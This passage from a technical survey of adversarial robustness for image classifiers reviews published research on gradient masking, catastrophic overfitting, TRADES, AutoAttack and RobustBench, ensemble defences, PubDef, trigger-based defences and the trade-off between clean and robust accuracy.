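The reversal comes from a loophole in the training objective. Single-step training lowers the loss at one point, x_FGSM, where the FGSM step lands. There are two very different ways for a flexible model to make that loss small:

L(f(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max L(f(x + δ), y) ≈ 0

L(f(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max L(f(x + δ), y)

In the first case, the loss is low everywhere within the budget and the model is robust. In the second, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum, the loss is high somewhere within the budget, but the FGSM step no longer leads there. The two cases are indistinguishable during training because the loss is computed only at x_FGSM.

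An example is a model with a single input at 0 and a perturbation budget of 1. The loss is 3 at −1 and 0.1 at +1, so the attacker should move left. But the loss slopes upwards to the right in a tiny region around 0, so FGSM moves the input to +1, where the loss is 0.1. A surrogate without this local slope has a gradient that points left, and the perturbation computed on it raises the target's loss to 3.

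This is gradient masking, the same flaw that Papernot and colleagues found in defensive distillation. Tramèr and colleagues found several signs of it in the trained network. On average, the single-step attack produced 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found on the ordinary Inception v3, and 7% on the trained one. The cosine between the single-step and iterative perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

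The trained network's gradients had an average length of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network. The loss was therefore steep near the image but sloped in directions unhelpful to an attacker, a case where the linear account of transfer fails.

Perturbations made on the trained network were also weak against other models. Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of images with these perturbations, compared with 39.2% for perturbations made on the ordinary Inception v3. Training had made the attack worse at finding effective perturbations. If the network had simply learned to resist them, perturbations computed on it should still have worked on other models.

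#### A random step first

If the loss surface is distorted only close to the image, an attacker can move out of that region before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by half the allowed perturbation, then used the other half for a single gradient step. This attack computes only one gradient, as FGSM does, but it raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random step reached 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient.

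Training on this randomised attack didn't solve the problem either. On MNIST, a convolutional network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of the randomised single-step examples, but only 18.0% of examples made with 20 steps of PGD. As their main remedy, Tramèr and colleagues took some of the training perturbations from other, fixed models, whose gradients the network in training can't distort.

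#### Why the reversal is a warning sign

A white-box attacker can choose to ignore the target's weights and use a surrogate, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as any transfer attack with the same budget. If a transfer attack does better in a test, the white-box attack used there was weak, and the robust accuracy measured with it is too high.

The comparison has to use the strongest white-box attack available. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST results, FGSM perturbations transferred from a different architecture lowered accuracy slightly more than white-box FGSM did, to 95.4% against 95.6%. This reversal doesn't indicate a problem with the defence, because white-box PGD lowered accuracy further, to 89.3%. The absence of a reversal doesn't show that a defence works either, since both attacks may be weak. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of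 70% against FGSM at ε = 0.7, even though a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell them apart.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can also fail abruptly, which is called catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes more robust for several epochs, and then its accuracy against PGD collapses towards zero, sometimes within a single epoch. Its accuracy against the training attack rises at the same time, so someone who monitors only that accuracy sees an improvement.

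One remedy, from *Fast is better than free* (2020), starts each FGSM step from a random point within the budget. The trainer also runs a short PGD attack on some training images from time to time and stops when accuracy drops. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) goes after the wrinkle more directly. It adds a penalty to the loss:

1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

where η is a random shift within the budget. The penalty is zero when the gradient at the image points the same way as the gradient nearby, which is what a single-step attack needs in order to work. It costs extra computation, because the trainer has to differentiate through the gradients themselves.

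With these precautions, single-step training can produce real robustness. RobustBench lists CIFAR-10 models from the two papers at 43.21% and 43.93%, almost level with Mądry and colleagues' 44.04%, although both use a smaller network. But a random start alone is not always enough, as Tramèr and colleagues' 18.0% on MNIST shows.

### TRADES

The min-max objective trains only on perturbed images and has no setting for how much accuracy on clean images to give up. In 2019, Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced TRADES, a loss with two terms and a dial between them:

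L(f(x), y) + β · max D(f(x), f(x + δ)), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image, which rewards the model for predicting the correct label y. The second measures how far a perturbation can move the model's output from its output on the clean image, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. The second term doesn't include y, so it rewards the model for giving the same answer throughout the budget, whether or not that answer is right.

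Each term addresses one way a model can fail under attack. The first reduces misclassification of unaltered images. The second pushes decision boundaries away from the data, which makes it harder for an attacker to move a correctly classified image across one.

Suppose a model choosing between two labels gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the worst perturbed version. The first term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 1 the total is 0.33, and with β = 6 it is 1.46, nearly all of it from the second term. Raising β makes the model's predictions more stable under perturbation but usually lowers its accuracy on clean images.

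On RobustBench, the TRADES model has 84.92% clean and 53.08% robust accuracy, while Mądry and colleagues' model, which has the same architecture, has 87.14% and 44.04%. The new loss may not account for all of the nine-point gain in robust accuracy. TRADES was evaluated with a very slightly smaller perturbation budget, and plain PGD training later reached 53.42% on a larger network with early stopping.

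### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers once chose their own attacks to test their own defences, and a weak choice made a defence look good. AutoAttack reduces that freedom by running four attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual loss, with a step size that adjusts itself when progress stalls.
- APGD-T aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss that stays the same if someone multiplies all the model's scores by a constant. This matters because very large scores can shrink the usual loss's gradient to zero.
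- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and checks whether it fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. In a small demonstration in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran plain PGD on 50 CIFAR-10 images, which left a model with 58% accuracy. Two of AutoAttack's attacks lowered it to 52%.

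Croce and colleagues also restrict which defences can enter the leaderboard. The model's gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, and it must classify without using randomness or running an optimisation loop. In their experience, defences that break these rules, other than those with a provable guarantee, often only make gradients harder to use. The rules exclude many input filters, such as those that round pixel values, so the leaderboard is little help in judging them.

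The best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, is 73.71%, from a model with 93.68% clean accuracy. For ImageNet at 4/255 it is 59.68%, with 78.62% clean accuracy. Undefended models have zero robust accuracy on both. The ImageNet budget is a quarter of the 16/255 common in research on transfer attacks, so the 59.68% figure is weak evidence of how the model would fare against those attacks at that budget.

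The leaderboard is also out of date. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained models with undefended ones and found that none of the 186 was newer than 2024. The leaderboard's ImageNet list is missing at least one stronger result, the 71.0% under AutoAttack that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports for a model with a billion parameters.

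### Where the gains came from

The best CIFAR-10 score has risen by almost 30 points since Mądry and colleagues' model, mainly through more data, larger networks and longer training.

More training data produced the clearest improvement. RobustBench lists two versions of the same large network from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020). The version trained on CIFAR-10 alone has 57.14% robust accuracy, and the version trained with extra images has 65.87%. A network can learn to resist attacks on its 50,000 training images without resisting attacks on new ones, and training on more images narrows that gap.

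Trainers can also fit a generative model to CIFAR-10, have it produce millions of new images, and add those to the adversarial training set. A large network trained with 100 million generated images reached 66.10% robust accuracy in 2021. In 2023, a network of the same size reached 70.69% with half as many images from a better generator. The current leader used 300 million. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, so it lists these models alongside others trained on only the original 50,000 images.

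Larger networks help because a robust boundary needs a more complicated shape to go around a whole box of allowed perturbations instead of a single point. When Mądry and colleagues applied PGD training to very small networks, some gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had made them accurate. But size does little without extra data, and in the 2020 work, moving from a large network to a larger one without extra images added only 0.3 points. With 100 million generated images, moving from a small network to a medium one added 4.9 points, and moving from medium to large added another 2.7.

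*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) found that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then declines, even as robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. This decline also occurs with PGD training and is slower than catastrophic overfitting. The early remedy was to stop training at the peak. With a large supply of generated images, the decline comes later or not at all, and longer training becomes beneficial.

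*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* combines all three on ImageNet. It starts with a low-compute pre-training stage and ends with a short, intensive stage, which made training on a billion images feasible. The resulting models also did better against perturbations in norms they had not trained on, by about 14 points in the ℓ2 norm.

### Masking on the leaderboard

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, so RobustBench accepts results from other attacks and ranks models by the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Four entries, each an adversarially trained base model with a component added afterwards, show how large the overestimate can be.

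| Added component and dataset | Base model | With component, AutoAttack | With component, lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, largest network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, smaller network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each row, the model with MeanSparse does better than the base model under AutoAttack but slightly worse under a better attack. MeanSparse flattens small variations in the network's internal features, which interferes with the gradients. The better attack keeps MeanSparse when running the model but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. RobustBench applied the same correction on CIFAR-100.

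A transfer attack succeeded against the neural ODE block, a layer that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The evaluators made perturbations on the base model, without the block, and tested the full model on these along with AutoAttack's, and accuracy dropped by seven points. Anyone who adds a component to a robust model already has a nearly ideal surrogate, the model without that component, so this check takes little work.

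Readers can easily miss these corrections. Bunzel, for example, uses the AutoAttack column and names the MeanSparse model, at 75.28%, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, although the base model does better under the stronger attack.

### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger reversal than the one in Inception v3. The image classifiers in the paper learn by trial and error. The network guesses a label, half the time purely at random, and receives a reward of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes rewarded guesses more likely.

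On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept 55.77% accuracy under a 250-step PGD attack, while an ordinary one kept 5.00%. Both were trained without adversarial examples. The ℓ2 budget was 7.0, which is fourteen times what RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10 in that norm and equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 32/255. It would be surprising if a network without adversarial training withstood so large a budget more than half the time, so the attack more likely failed than the network was robust.

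Gradient measurements also support this conclusion. On the ordinary network, the cosine similarity between successive PGD steps was about 0.8, so the attack kept moving in roughly one direction. On the network trained by reinforcement learning, it was about −0.2, so steps tended to undo each other. That network's gradients were also about a sixth as long as the ordinary network's.

Zou and colleagues then tried AutoAttack's components. The advantage almost vanished under APGD-CE (16.71% against 15.42%) and Square Attack (11.96% against 11.6%). They also transferred PGD perturbations among four networks with the same architecture. The table compares each network's accuracy on its own perturbations with its accuracy on those from the most effective of the other three.

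| Training of the target | Made on the target itself | Made on the best surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.81% | 7.18% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 5.74% | 9.53% |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.84% | 7.92% |
| Reinforcement learning, with adversarial training | 46.91% | 22.56% |

The white-box attack is stronger than the surrogate attack on the two ordinary networks, but the surrogate attack is 41 points stronger on the network trained by reinforcement learning alone. Zou and colleagues rightly conclude that this training hides adversarial examples from gradient attacks without removing them. They still see a practical benefit in making attackers work harder, but by their figures, training an ordinary network as a surrogate takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about 300 minutes for the defended network.

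They recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, which they regard as complementary layers of defence. The combination does better than ordinary adversarial training both under APGD-CE (36.27% versus 24.87%) and against transferred perturbations. The transfer results don't depend on the target's gradients, so some of the gain is probably real. But the last row of the table shows a reversal of 24 points, and much of the apparent robustness to PGD must come from masking.

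The baseline was also weak. Both adversarially trained networks used the TRADES loss with single-step FGSM perturbations of 3/255, far smaller than those in the PGD test. It is still unknown whether reinforcement learning helps a network trained on strong PGD perturbations.

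## Training on perturbations made on other models

Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy for gradient masking. It trains a network on perturbations made on other, fixed models as well as perturbations made on the network itself. A later defence, PubDef, trains only on clean images and transferred perturbations.

### Ensemble adversarial training

For each batch of training images, the trainer does the following:

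1. Choose a source at random, either the network in training or one of the fixed models.
2. Make single-step perturbations on that source for half the images in the batch.
3. Update the network on the whole batch, using the correct labels.

The fixed models never change, so the trainer can compute their gradients for the whole training set in advance.

Tramèr and colleagues also borrow a theorem from research on models that learn from several sources of data and then face a new one. Informally, if the network withstands the perturbations it trained on, its error on a future transfer attack is bounded, but this guarantee depends mostly on the attack being not much stronger, on average, than the ones in training.

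They tested the method on ImageNet at a budget of 16/256, using perturbations made on Inception v4 and two ResNets, which had not been used in the training. They ran five attacks on each network and on all three combined, for a total of 20 transfer attacks. The table gives top-1 error.

| Network and source of its training perturbations | Clean | Single-step, white-box | Worst of 20 transfer attacks |
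|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, none | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Inception v3, itself and two fixed models | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, itself and three fixed models | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, none | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, itself and two fixed models | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

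After this training, the worst transfer attack added only about seven percentage points to Inception ResNet v2's clean error. Adding a third fixed model barely helped Inception v3 against transferred perturbations, and it made the network more vulnerable to the white-box attack because it trained on fewer of its own perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from making perturbations on models other than the one being trained, and only marginally from using a variety of such models. White-box attacks with several steps, or with a random first step, still worked about as well as before.

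The transfer attacks in this test were weak by later standards. FGSM was the strongest, the iterative attacks transferred poorly, and combining the three surrogates didn't help. Wang and colleagues found in tests on undefended networks that attacks designed to transfer do far better. The gap is large enough that the theorem's condition fails, so we can infer little from the 27.0% figure about how the network would perform against those attacks.

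### The NIPS 2017 competition

A competition at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference provided a harder test, because other teams designed the attacks. They submitted programs that made perturbations without querying the defences, and the organisers scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. In the first development round, the Inception ResNet v2 model came first of 70 submissions with 95.3%, and the runner-up scored 89.9%. The images were chosen to be easy, and the model's accuracy on them without perturbations was 97.9%.

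Tramèr and colleagues then published the model, so attackers could compute perturbations on it directly. Most of the top defences in the final round built on it anyway. The winner, which used a learned denoiser, scored 95.3%. The runner-up randomly resized and padded inputs before passing them to the published model and scored 92.4%.

These averages were in the nineties, but some attacks cut the winner's accuracy to as low as 11.8%, and a real attacker would pick one of those. The defence with the best worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the published model. It kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, including those aimed at that model.

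### Ensembles whose members fail differently

A defender can deploy several networks and average their outputs instead of training one network on perturbations made on other models. This helps only if a perturbation that fools one network doesn't fool the rest, but networks trained separately on the same data tend to share weaknesses.

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, encourage the members to disagree about the wrong labels. The members all have to favour the correct label or accuracy suffers, but they needn't agree on the runner-up. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), deletes the correct label's probability from each member's output and scales the remaining probabilities to a vector of length 1. It then computes

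diversity = det(MᵀM)

where the columns of M are these vectors. The determinant is the squared volume that the vectors span. With two members it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine between their vectors. Suppose one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.08 and "deer" 0.06, and the other gives 0.06 and 0.08. The cosine is 0.96 and the diversity only 0.08. If one member puts all its doubt on "cat" and the other on "deer", the diversity is 1.

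Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity together with the entropy of the averaged output, which measures how widely the probability is spread. Pang and colleagues prove that the entropy term is necessary. Without it, the best solution is for every member to give the correct label a probability of 1, which leaves no probability on the other labels to vary between members.

The method in *DVERGE* (2020) works on the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023) writes its practical training loss for member i in essentially this form:

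min over hᵢ of E[ Σ L(hᵢ(x̃ⱼ), yₛ), over all members j ≠ i ]

Here x̃ⱼ is a training image xₛ with a small perturbation that makes one layer of member j respond as it would to a different image, and yₛ is the correct label for xₛ. Member i therefore learns to correctly classify the images that mislead member j, and every member is trained this way in turn.

#### Why perpendicular gradients are not enough

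By the linear account of transfer, a perturbation along one member's gradient does nothing to another member whose gradient is perpendicular to it. It would seem to follow that a trainer should simply make the gradients perpendicular. *TRS* (2021) proves bounds that show why this isn't sufficient. For a targeted attack on one member, the probability that it also works on another is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / (ℓ − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε²)

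provided the denominator is positive. The symbols mean the following:

- ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the two members' average losses on clean images.
- ℓ is the smallest loss that either gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean image.
- B is a limit on the length of their gradients.
- S is the highest cosine between the two gradients.
- β limits how fast each gradient changes as the input moves, so a small β means a smooth model.

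Going from parallel gradients (S = 1) to perpendicular ones (S = 0) only lowers the factor after εB from 2 to 1.71, because an attacker who moves in the direction halfway between two perpendicular gradients still gets 71% of the gain along each. The curvature term, βε², can matter far more. With ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2, ℓ = 5 and εB = 1, the bound for almost linear models is 6.7% if the gradients are parallel and 6.1% if they are perpendicular. If βε² is 3, the bound rises to 68% for perpendicular gradients, and there is no bound for parallel ones.

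TRS training therefore adds two penalties for each pair of members. The first is the absolute value of the cosine between their gradients, because the plain cosine would be lowest at −1, where the gradients point in opposite directions. The second is the largest gradient length that PGD can find near the image, which pushes the models to be smooth throughout that neighbourhood. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks on the ensemble.

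| Ensemble | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% |
| TRS with the cosine penalty only | 56.1% | 0.0% |
| TRS | 44.2% | 50.5% |

The ensemble with only the cosine penalty does fairly well under FGSM but has no robustness to PGD at half the budget, a clear case of gradient masking. Full TRS does worst under FGSM and best under PGD. These budgets are small, though, and at ε = 0.02, still below the usual 8/255, TRS has 15.1% accuracy under PGD.

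*TRS* also reports a transfer test that used perturbations made on ordinary ensembles. At ε = 0.06, TRS kept over 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while every other ensemble fell below 6%.

*PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang et al., 2024) later attacked these ensembles using a much wider range of surrogates. Under the most effective attack on CIFAR-10, DVERGE kept 33.4% accuracy and TRS 30.1%. Adding adversarial training raised them to 59.6% and 66.7%, but a single adversarially trained network kept 68.8%. The ensembles' weakness makes sense because their members are trained to differ from each other, while the attacker uses a model outside the ensemble. *PubDef* also adapted TRS so that one network's gradients had to differ from those of fixed public models. This reached 49.9%, far below the accuracy achieved by training on the transferred perturbations themselves.

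### PubDef and the attacker it assumes

PubDef defends against an attacker who downloads a public model, runs a known attack on it and submits the result. This attacker has full access to every public model for the task, but can't train or fine-tune a network or make long series of queries. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that an operator can deal with other attackers through measures such as keeping the weights secret and monitoring queries, but that such measures don't stop a perturbation made on a downloaded model.

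With *s* public models and *a* attack algorithms, the attacker has only *s* × *a* options, so the contest becomes a game with a finite payoff matrix. In the simple version, the defender trains one network against each option and chooses among these networks. Each entry in the matrix is the accuracy of one defended network under one attack. If the defender always used the same network, the attacker could choose the attack that network handles worst, so the defender's best strategy is usually to choose at random.

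Suppose there are two attacks and two defended networks, each with 95% accuracy against the attack it trained on and 45% against the other. If the defender tosses a coin to choose between the networks, the expected accuracy is 70% whichever attack the attacker uses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that an optimal randomized strategy exists, and linear programming can find it. For four public CIFAR-10 models attacked with PGD, Sitawarin and colleagues calculated an accuracy of 73.0% when both sides play optimally.

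But nothing forces the defender to choose between specialists. Sitawarin and colleagues trained a single network on all four attacks together, and its accuracy against them ranged from 90.4% to 96.3%. The training loss is

L(f(x), y) + Σ πᵢ L(f(xᵢ), y), over all attacks i

where xᵢ is the image as perturbed by attack i and πᵢ is the weight on that attack. In this larger game the minimax theorem no longer applies, and there is no known efficient way to find the optimal strategies, so the weights are a matter of trial and error. The trainer can weight all attacks equally, pick one at random for each update, or give more weight to those that currently cause a high loss.

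With this loss, the trainer can make all the perturbations beforehand because, unlike the min-max objective, it doesn't require a search for the worst perturbation against the current network. Sitawarin and colleagues estimate that 50 epochs of PubDef take about half as long as 50 epochs of adversarial training. The perturbations can also be reused in later runs.

#### Which public models to train on

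Training on every public model would take a lot of compute, so PubDef uses three or four. How those models were trained matters most. Sitawarin and colleagues sort them into four groups: ordinary models, models adversarially trained in the ℓ∞ norm, models adversarially trained in the ℓ2 norm, and models trained to handle corruptions such as noise and blur. They start with the most robust model in each group and replace it if another model in the group produces much more damaging perturbations. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet they left out the ℓ2 group because such public models were hard to find.

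On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the best transfer attack was 88.6% with all four groups. It fell by 5.2 points without the ordinary model, 8.0 without the ℓ∞ model, 28.5 without the ℓ2 model and 31.7 without the corruption model. Using up to 24 models instead of four raised accuracy under attack by only about a point and lowered clean accuracy by about a point.

### How PubDef performed

The test covered 24 public models for each dataset, 12 ordinary and 12 robust, and 11 attack algorithms. Training had used three or four of the 264 model-attack combinations. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the most damaging combination.

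| Defence | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% / 0.0% | 81.5% / 0.0% | 80.4% / 0.0% |
| Best adversarially trained model of the same architecture | 85.3% / 68.8% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 63.0% / 36.2% |
| TRS with adversarial training | 86.9% / 66.7% | 63.9% / 39.1% | not tested |
| PubDef | 96.1% / 88.6% | 76.2% / 50.8% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

The 63.0% on ImageNet comes from weighting attacks by their current loss. Equal weights gave 62.3%, and one random attack per update gave 58.6%.

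PubDef's main advantage is that it reduces clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than two percentage points, while adversarial training of the same ResNet-50 architecture reduces it by 17. This advantage is specific to the architecture, however, since the best ImageNet model on RobustBench matches PubDef's clean accuracy of 78.6%.

The ImageNet comparison may also overstate PubDef's advantage. The baseline is a ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues released in 2020, and the 24 surrogates include a ResNet-50 from the same work. If this is the same network, and the evaluators used it to attack the baseline, then the baseline's 36.2% was measured under a white-box attack. CIFAR-100 seems to have a similar overlap. On CIFAR-10, where the baseline isn't among the surrogates, PubDef still leads by almost 20 points.

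The worst case here is the single worst combination over the whole test set. An attacker who can submit several versions of the same image could try a different combination each time and would probably do better.

### When PubDef's assumptions fail

On ImageNet, PubDef's accuracy was 70.6% against the combinations of attack and public surrogate model used in training. Accuracy was 68.6% when only the surrogate was new and 63.0% when the attack was new, so new attacks reduced it more than new surrogates did. On CIFAR-10, the total loss was only 1.7 points. Some of the surrogates counted as new were not entirely so, because Sitawarin and colleagues had compared them when deciding on swaps.

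A possible explanation is that transferred perturbations occupy a small part of the space within the perturbation budget, so a few examples are enough to learn it. Perturbations made on different ℓ∞-trained models had an average cosine similarity of 0.23, and those made on ℓ2-trained models 0.24. The average for ordinary models was only 0.04, so the explanation doesn't account for the results with those models.

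The 11 attacks include momentum and several input transformations, but not the strongest methods in Wang and colleagues' comparison, such as OPS. Plain PGD did better than most of the others, which is odd because it usually transfers poorly. Perturbations made on four models at once left 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so they were weaker than those from the best single model. Sitawarin and colleagues did not try more sophisticated ways of combining models, however.

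An attacker with access to the weights can reduce PubDef's accuracy to 0% by running PGD with enough steps. The training lowers the loss at only a few points around each image, which leaves the model vulnerable to other perturbations within the budget. An operator who ships the model inside an app or a car should assume that someone will extract it.

On CIFAR-10, 1,000 queries of Square Attack cut PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the adversarially trained network. Adding random noise to each input closed this gap. At the higher of two noise levels, PubDef kept 79.8% accuracy under attack and the adversarially trained network 78.9%, but PubDef's accuracy on clean inputs fell to 88.9%. The 2023 draft, *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models*, had called it unclear whether known defences against queries would work against a knowledgeable attacker.

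Sitawarin and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could collect data, train a private surrogate and perhaps bypass the defence, but they did not measure this. This is probably the most important gap, because their attacker differs from the usual one in transfer research in being barred from training a surrogate. That restriction is plausible for a bank with private data, but anyone can download ImageNet, and the code for PubDef is public. An attacker could use the same training method to produce a surrogate much closer to the target than any of the 24 surrogates. Transferred perturbations did far more damage to Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network when the surrogate's training matched the target's.

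### Trigger activation

Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Model Resistant to Transferable Adversarial Examples via Trigger Activation*, use no adversarial examples in training at all. They add one fixed pattern, the trigger τ, to every input. The network learns to classify x + τ correctly and to guess at random when it sees x alone:

L(f(x + τ), y) + D(f(x), uniform)

The second term measures how far the output on the plain image is from giving every label the same probability. In use, the operator adds the trigger to each incoming image, including any an attacker has perturbed.

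The idea is to give the loss one very steep direction, −τ, which removes the trigger. A perturbation made on an ordinary surrogate has no particular reason to point that way. Yu and colleagues support this with a bound. With C classes, random guessing has a loss of ln C, and the loss with the trigger is close to zero. If the loss is a straight line in between, a perturbation of size ε can undo at most a fraction ε/εₜ of a trigger of size εₜ, so the average loss is at most

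(ε/εₜ) · ln C

For ten classes, a budget of 8/255 and a trigger of 64/255, this comes to 0.29. But the proof takes the perturbation outside the average over images, which is valid only if every image receives the same perturbation, and PGD makes a different one for each image. The bound therefore doesn't cover the attacks in the experiments and is better read as motivation.

In the stronger version, the trigger is learned along with the network and can be larger in some places than in others. The table compares this version with PGD adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. Each figure is an average over several targets, and the attack results are also averaged over several ordinary surrogates.

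| | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, trigger | 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 100 ImageNet classes, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.31% | 91.93% | 57.29% | 77.14% |
| PGD | 82.19% | 85.49% | 56.77% | 70.96% |
| L2T | 81.05% | 77.33% | 55.74% | 59.17% |
| Mean over all attacks | 82.26% | 83.91% | 56.31% | 66.41% |

The trigger keeps much more clean accuracy than adversarial training, and training a ResNet-18 with it on CIFAR-10 took 0.86 hours instead of 3.6. Its lead in robustness depends on weak attacks. Under L2T, which transfers far better than PGD, the lead shrinks from 14 points to three on ImageNet, and adversarial training is more robust on CIFAR-10. These results are also averages over surrogates, which makes them more lenient than PubDef's worst case. Yu and colleagues do not compare the trigger with PubDef.

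The trigger also has to stay secret. An attacker who knows it can subtract it and return the network to random guessing, if the perturbation budget is large enough. Knowing only the training method also helps an attacker. When the attacker trained a surrogate the same way on CIFAR-10, the defence's average accuracy over four attacks fell from 83.4% to 62.0%. The accuracy of adversarial training fell less, from 82.9% to 67.3%, when the surrogates were also adversarially trained.

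## What adversarial training costs and where it fails

PubDef and the trigger appeal to operators mainly because they lose less clean accuracy than adversarial training does. Clean accuracy matters because nearly all inputs come from people who aren't attacking the model. Adversarial training also takes more data and computing power, doesn't guarantee protection against kinds of change left out of training, and produces models that make unusually good surrogates.

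### The loss of clean accuracy

Researchers who present a robust model usually report its clean and robust accuracy without saying how accurate an ordinary model would be. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, from the best ordinary model on a public leaderboard and from an ordinary model with the same architecture.

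| Dataset and budget | Average clean accuracy of robust models | Difference from best ordinary model | Difference from same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, though it covers only the 90 models for which Bunzel found an exact match. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, was trained on billions of images with text, so much of the 18-point gap is not due to adversarial training. CoCa's score also tops Bunzel's list of models trained without extra data, so that filter evidently failed. But Bunzel took the ordinary ImageNet figures from older training recipes, which makes the loss look smaller than it would against a well-trained model today. Bunzel took all the figures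 from published results and did not re-run any experiments.

Averages over seven years of models also hide how much clean accuracy has improved. Robust CIFAR-10 models from 2020 average 84.6% clean accuracy, and those from 2023 average 93.2%. The most robust one reaches 93.68%, only about two points below ordinary networks of the same family. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, where the ten most robust models still average 21 points less than the best ordinary one.

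### Whether the loss is unavoidable

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, splits robust error into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack, and boundary error is the share that it gets wrong only under attack. The TRADES model on RobustBench has a natural error of 15.1% and a boundary error of 31.8%. Researchers disagree about whether both can approach zero at once.

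In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which a classifier can't be both highly accurate and robust to adversarial examples. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

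When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature gives the right label about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 moves that average to −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same attack hardly moves the strong feature, which is +1 or −1, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

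A cleverer classifier can't have both advantages. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. On clean data, this nearly always means that the label is −1 and the strong feature came out wrong, which happens 5% of the time. Under attack, it usually means that the label is +1 and the attacker has shifted the weak features, which happens 95% of the time. The inputs look the same, so the classifier has to choose which group to get wrong. Each clean error it accepts gains it at most 19 correct answers under attack. With clean accuracy of 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

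0.95/0.05 · δ = 19δ

On some data distributions, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More data wouldn't raise these limits, because they come from the distribution itself.

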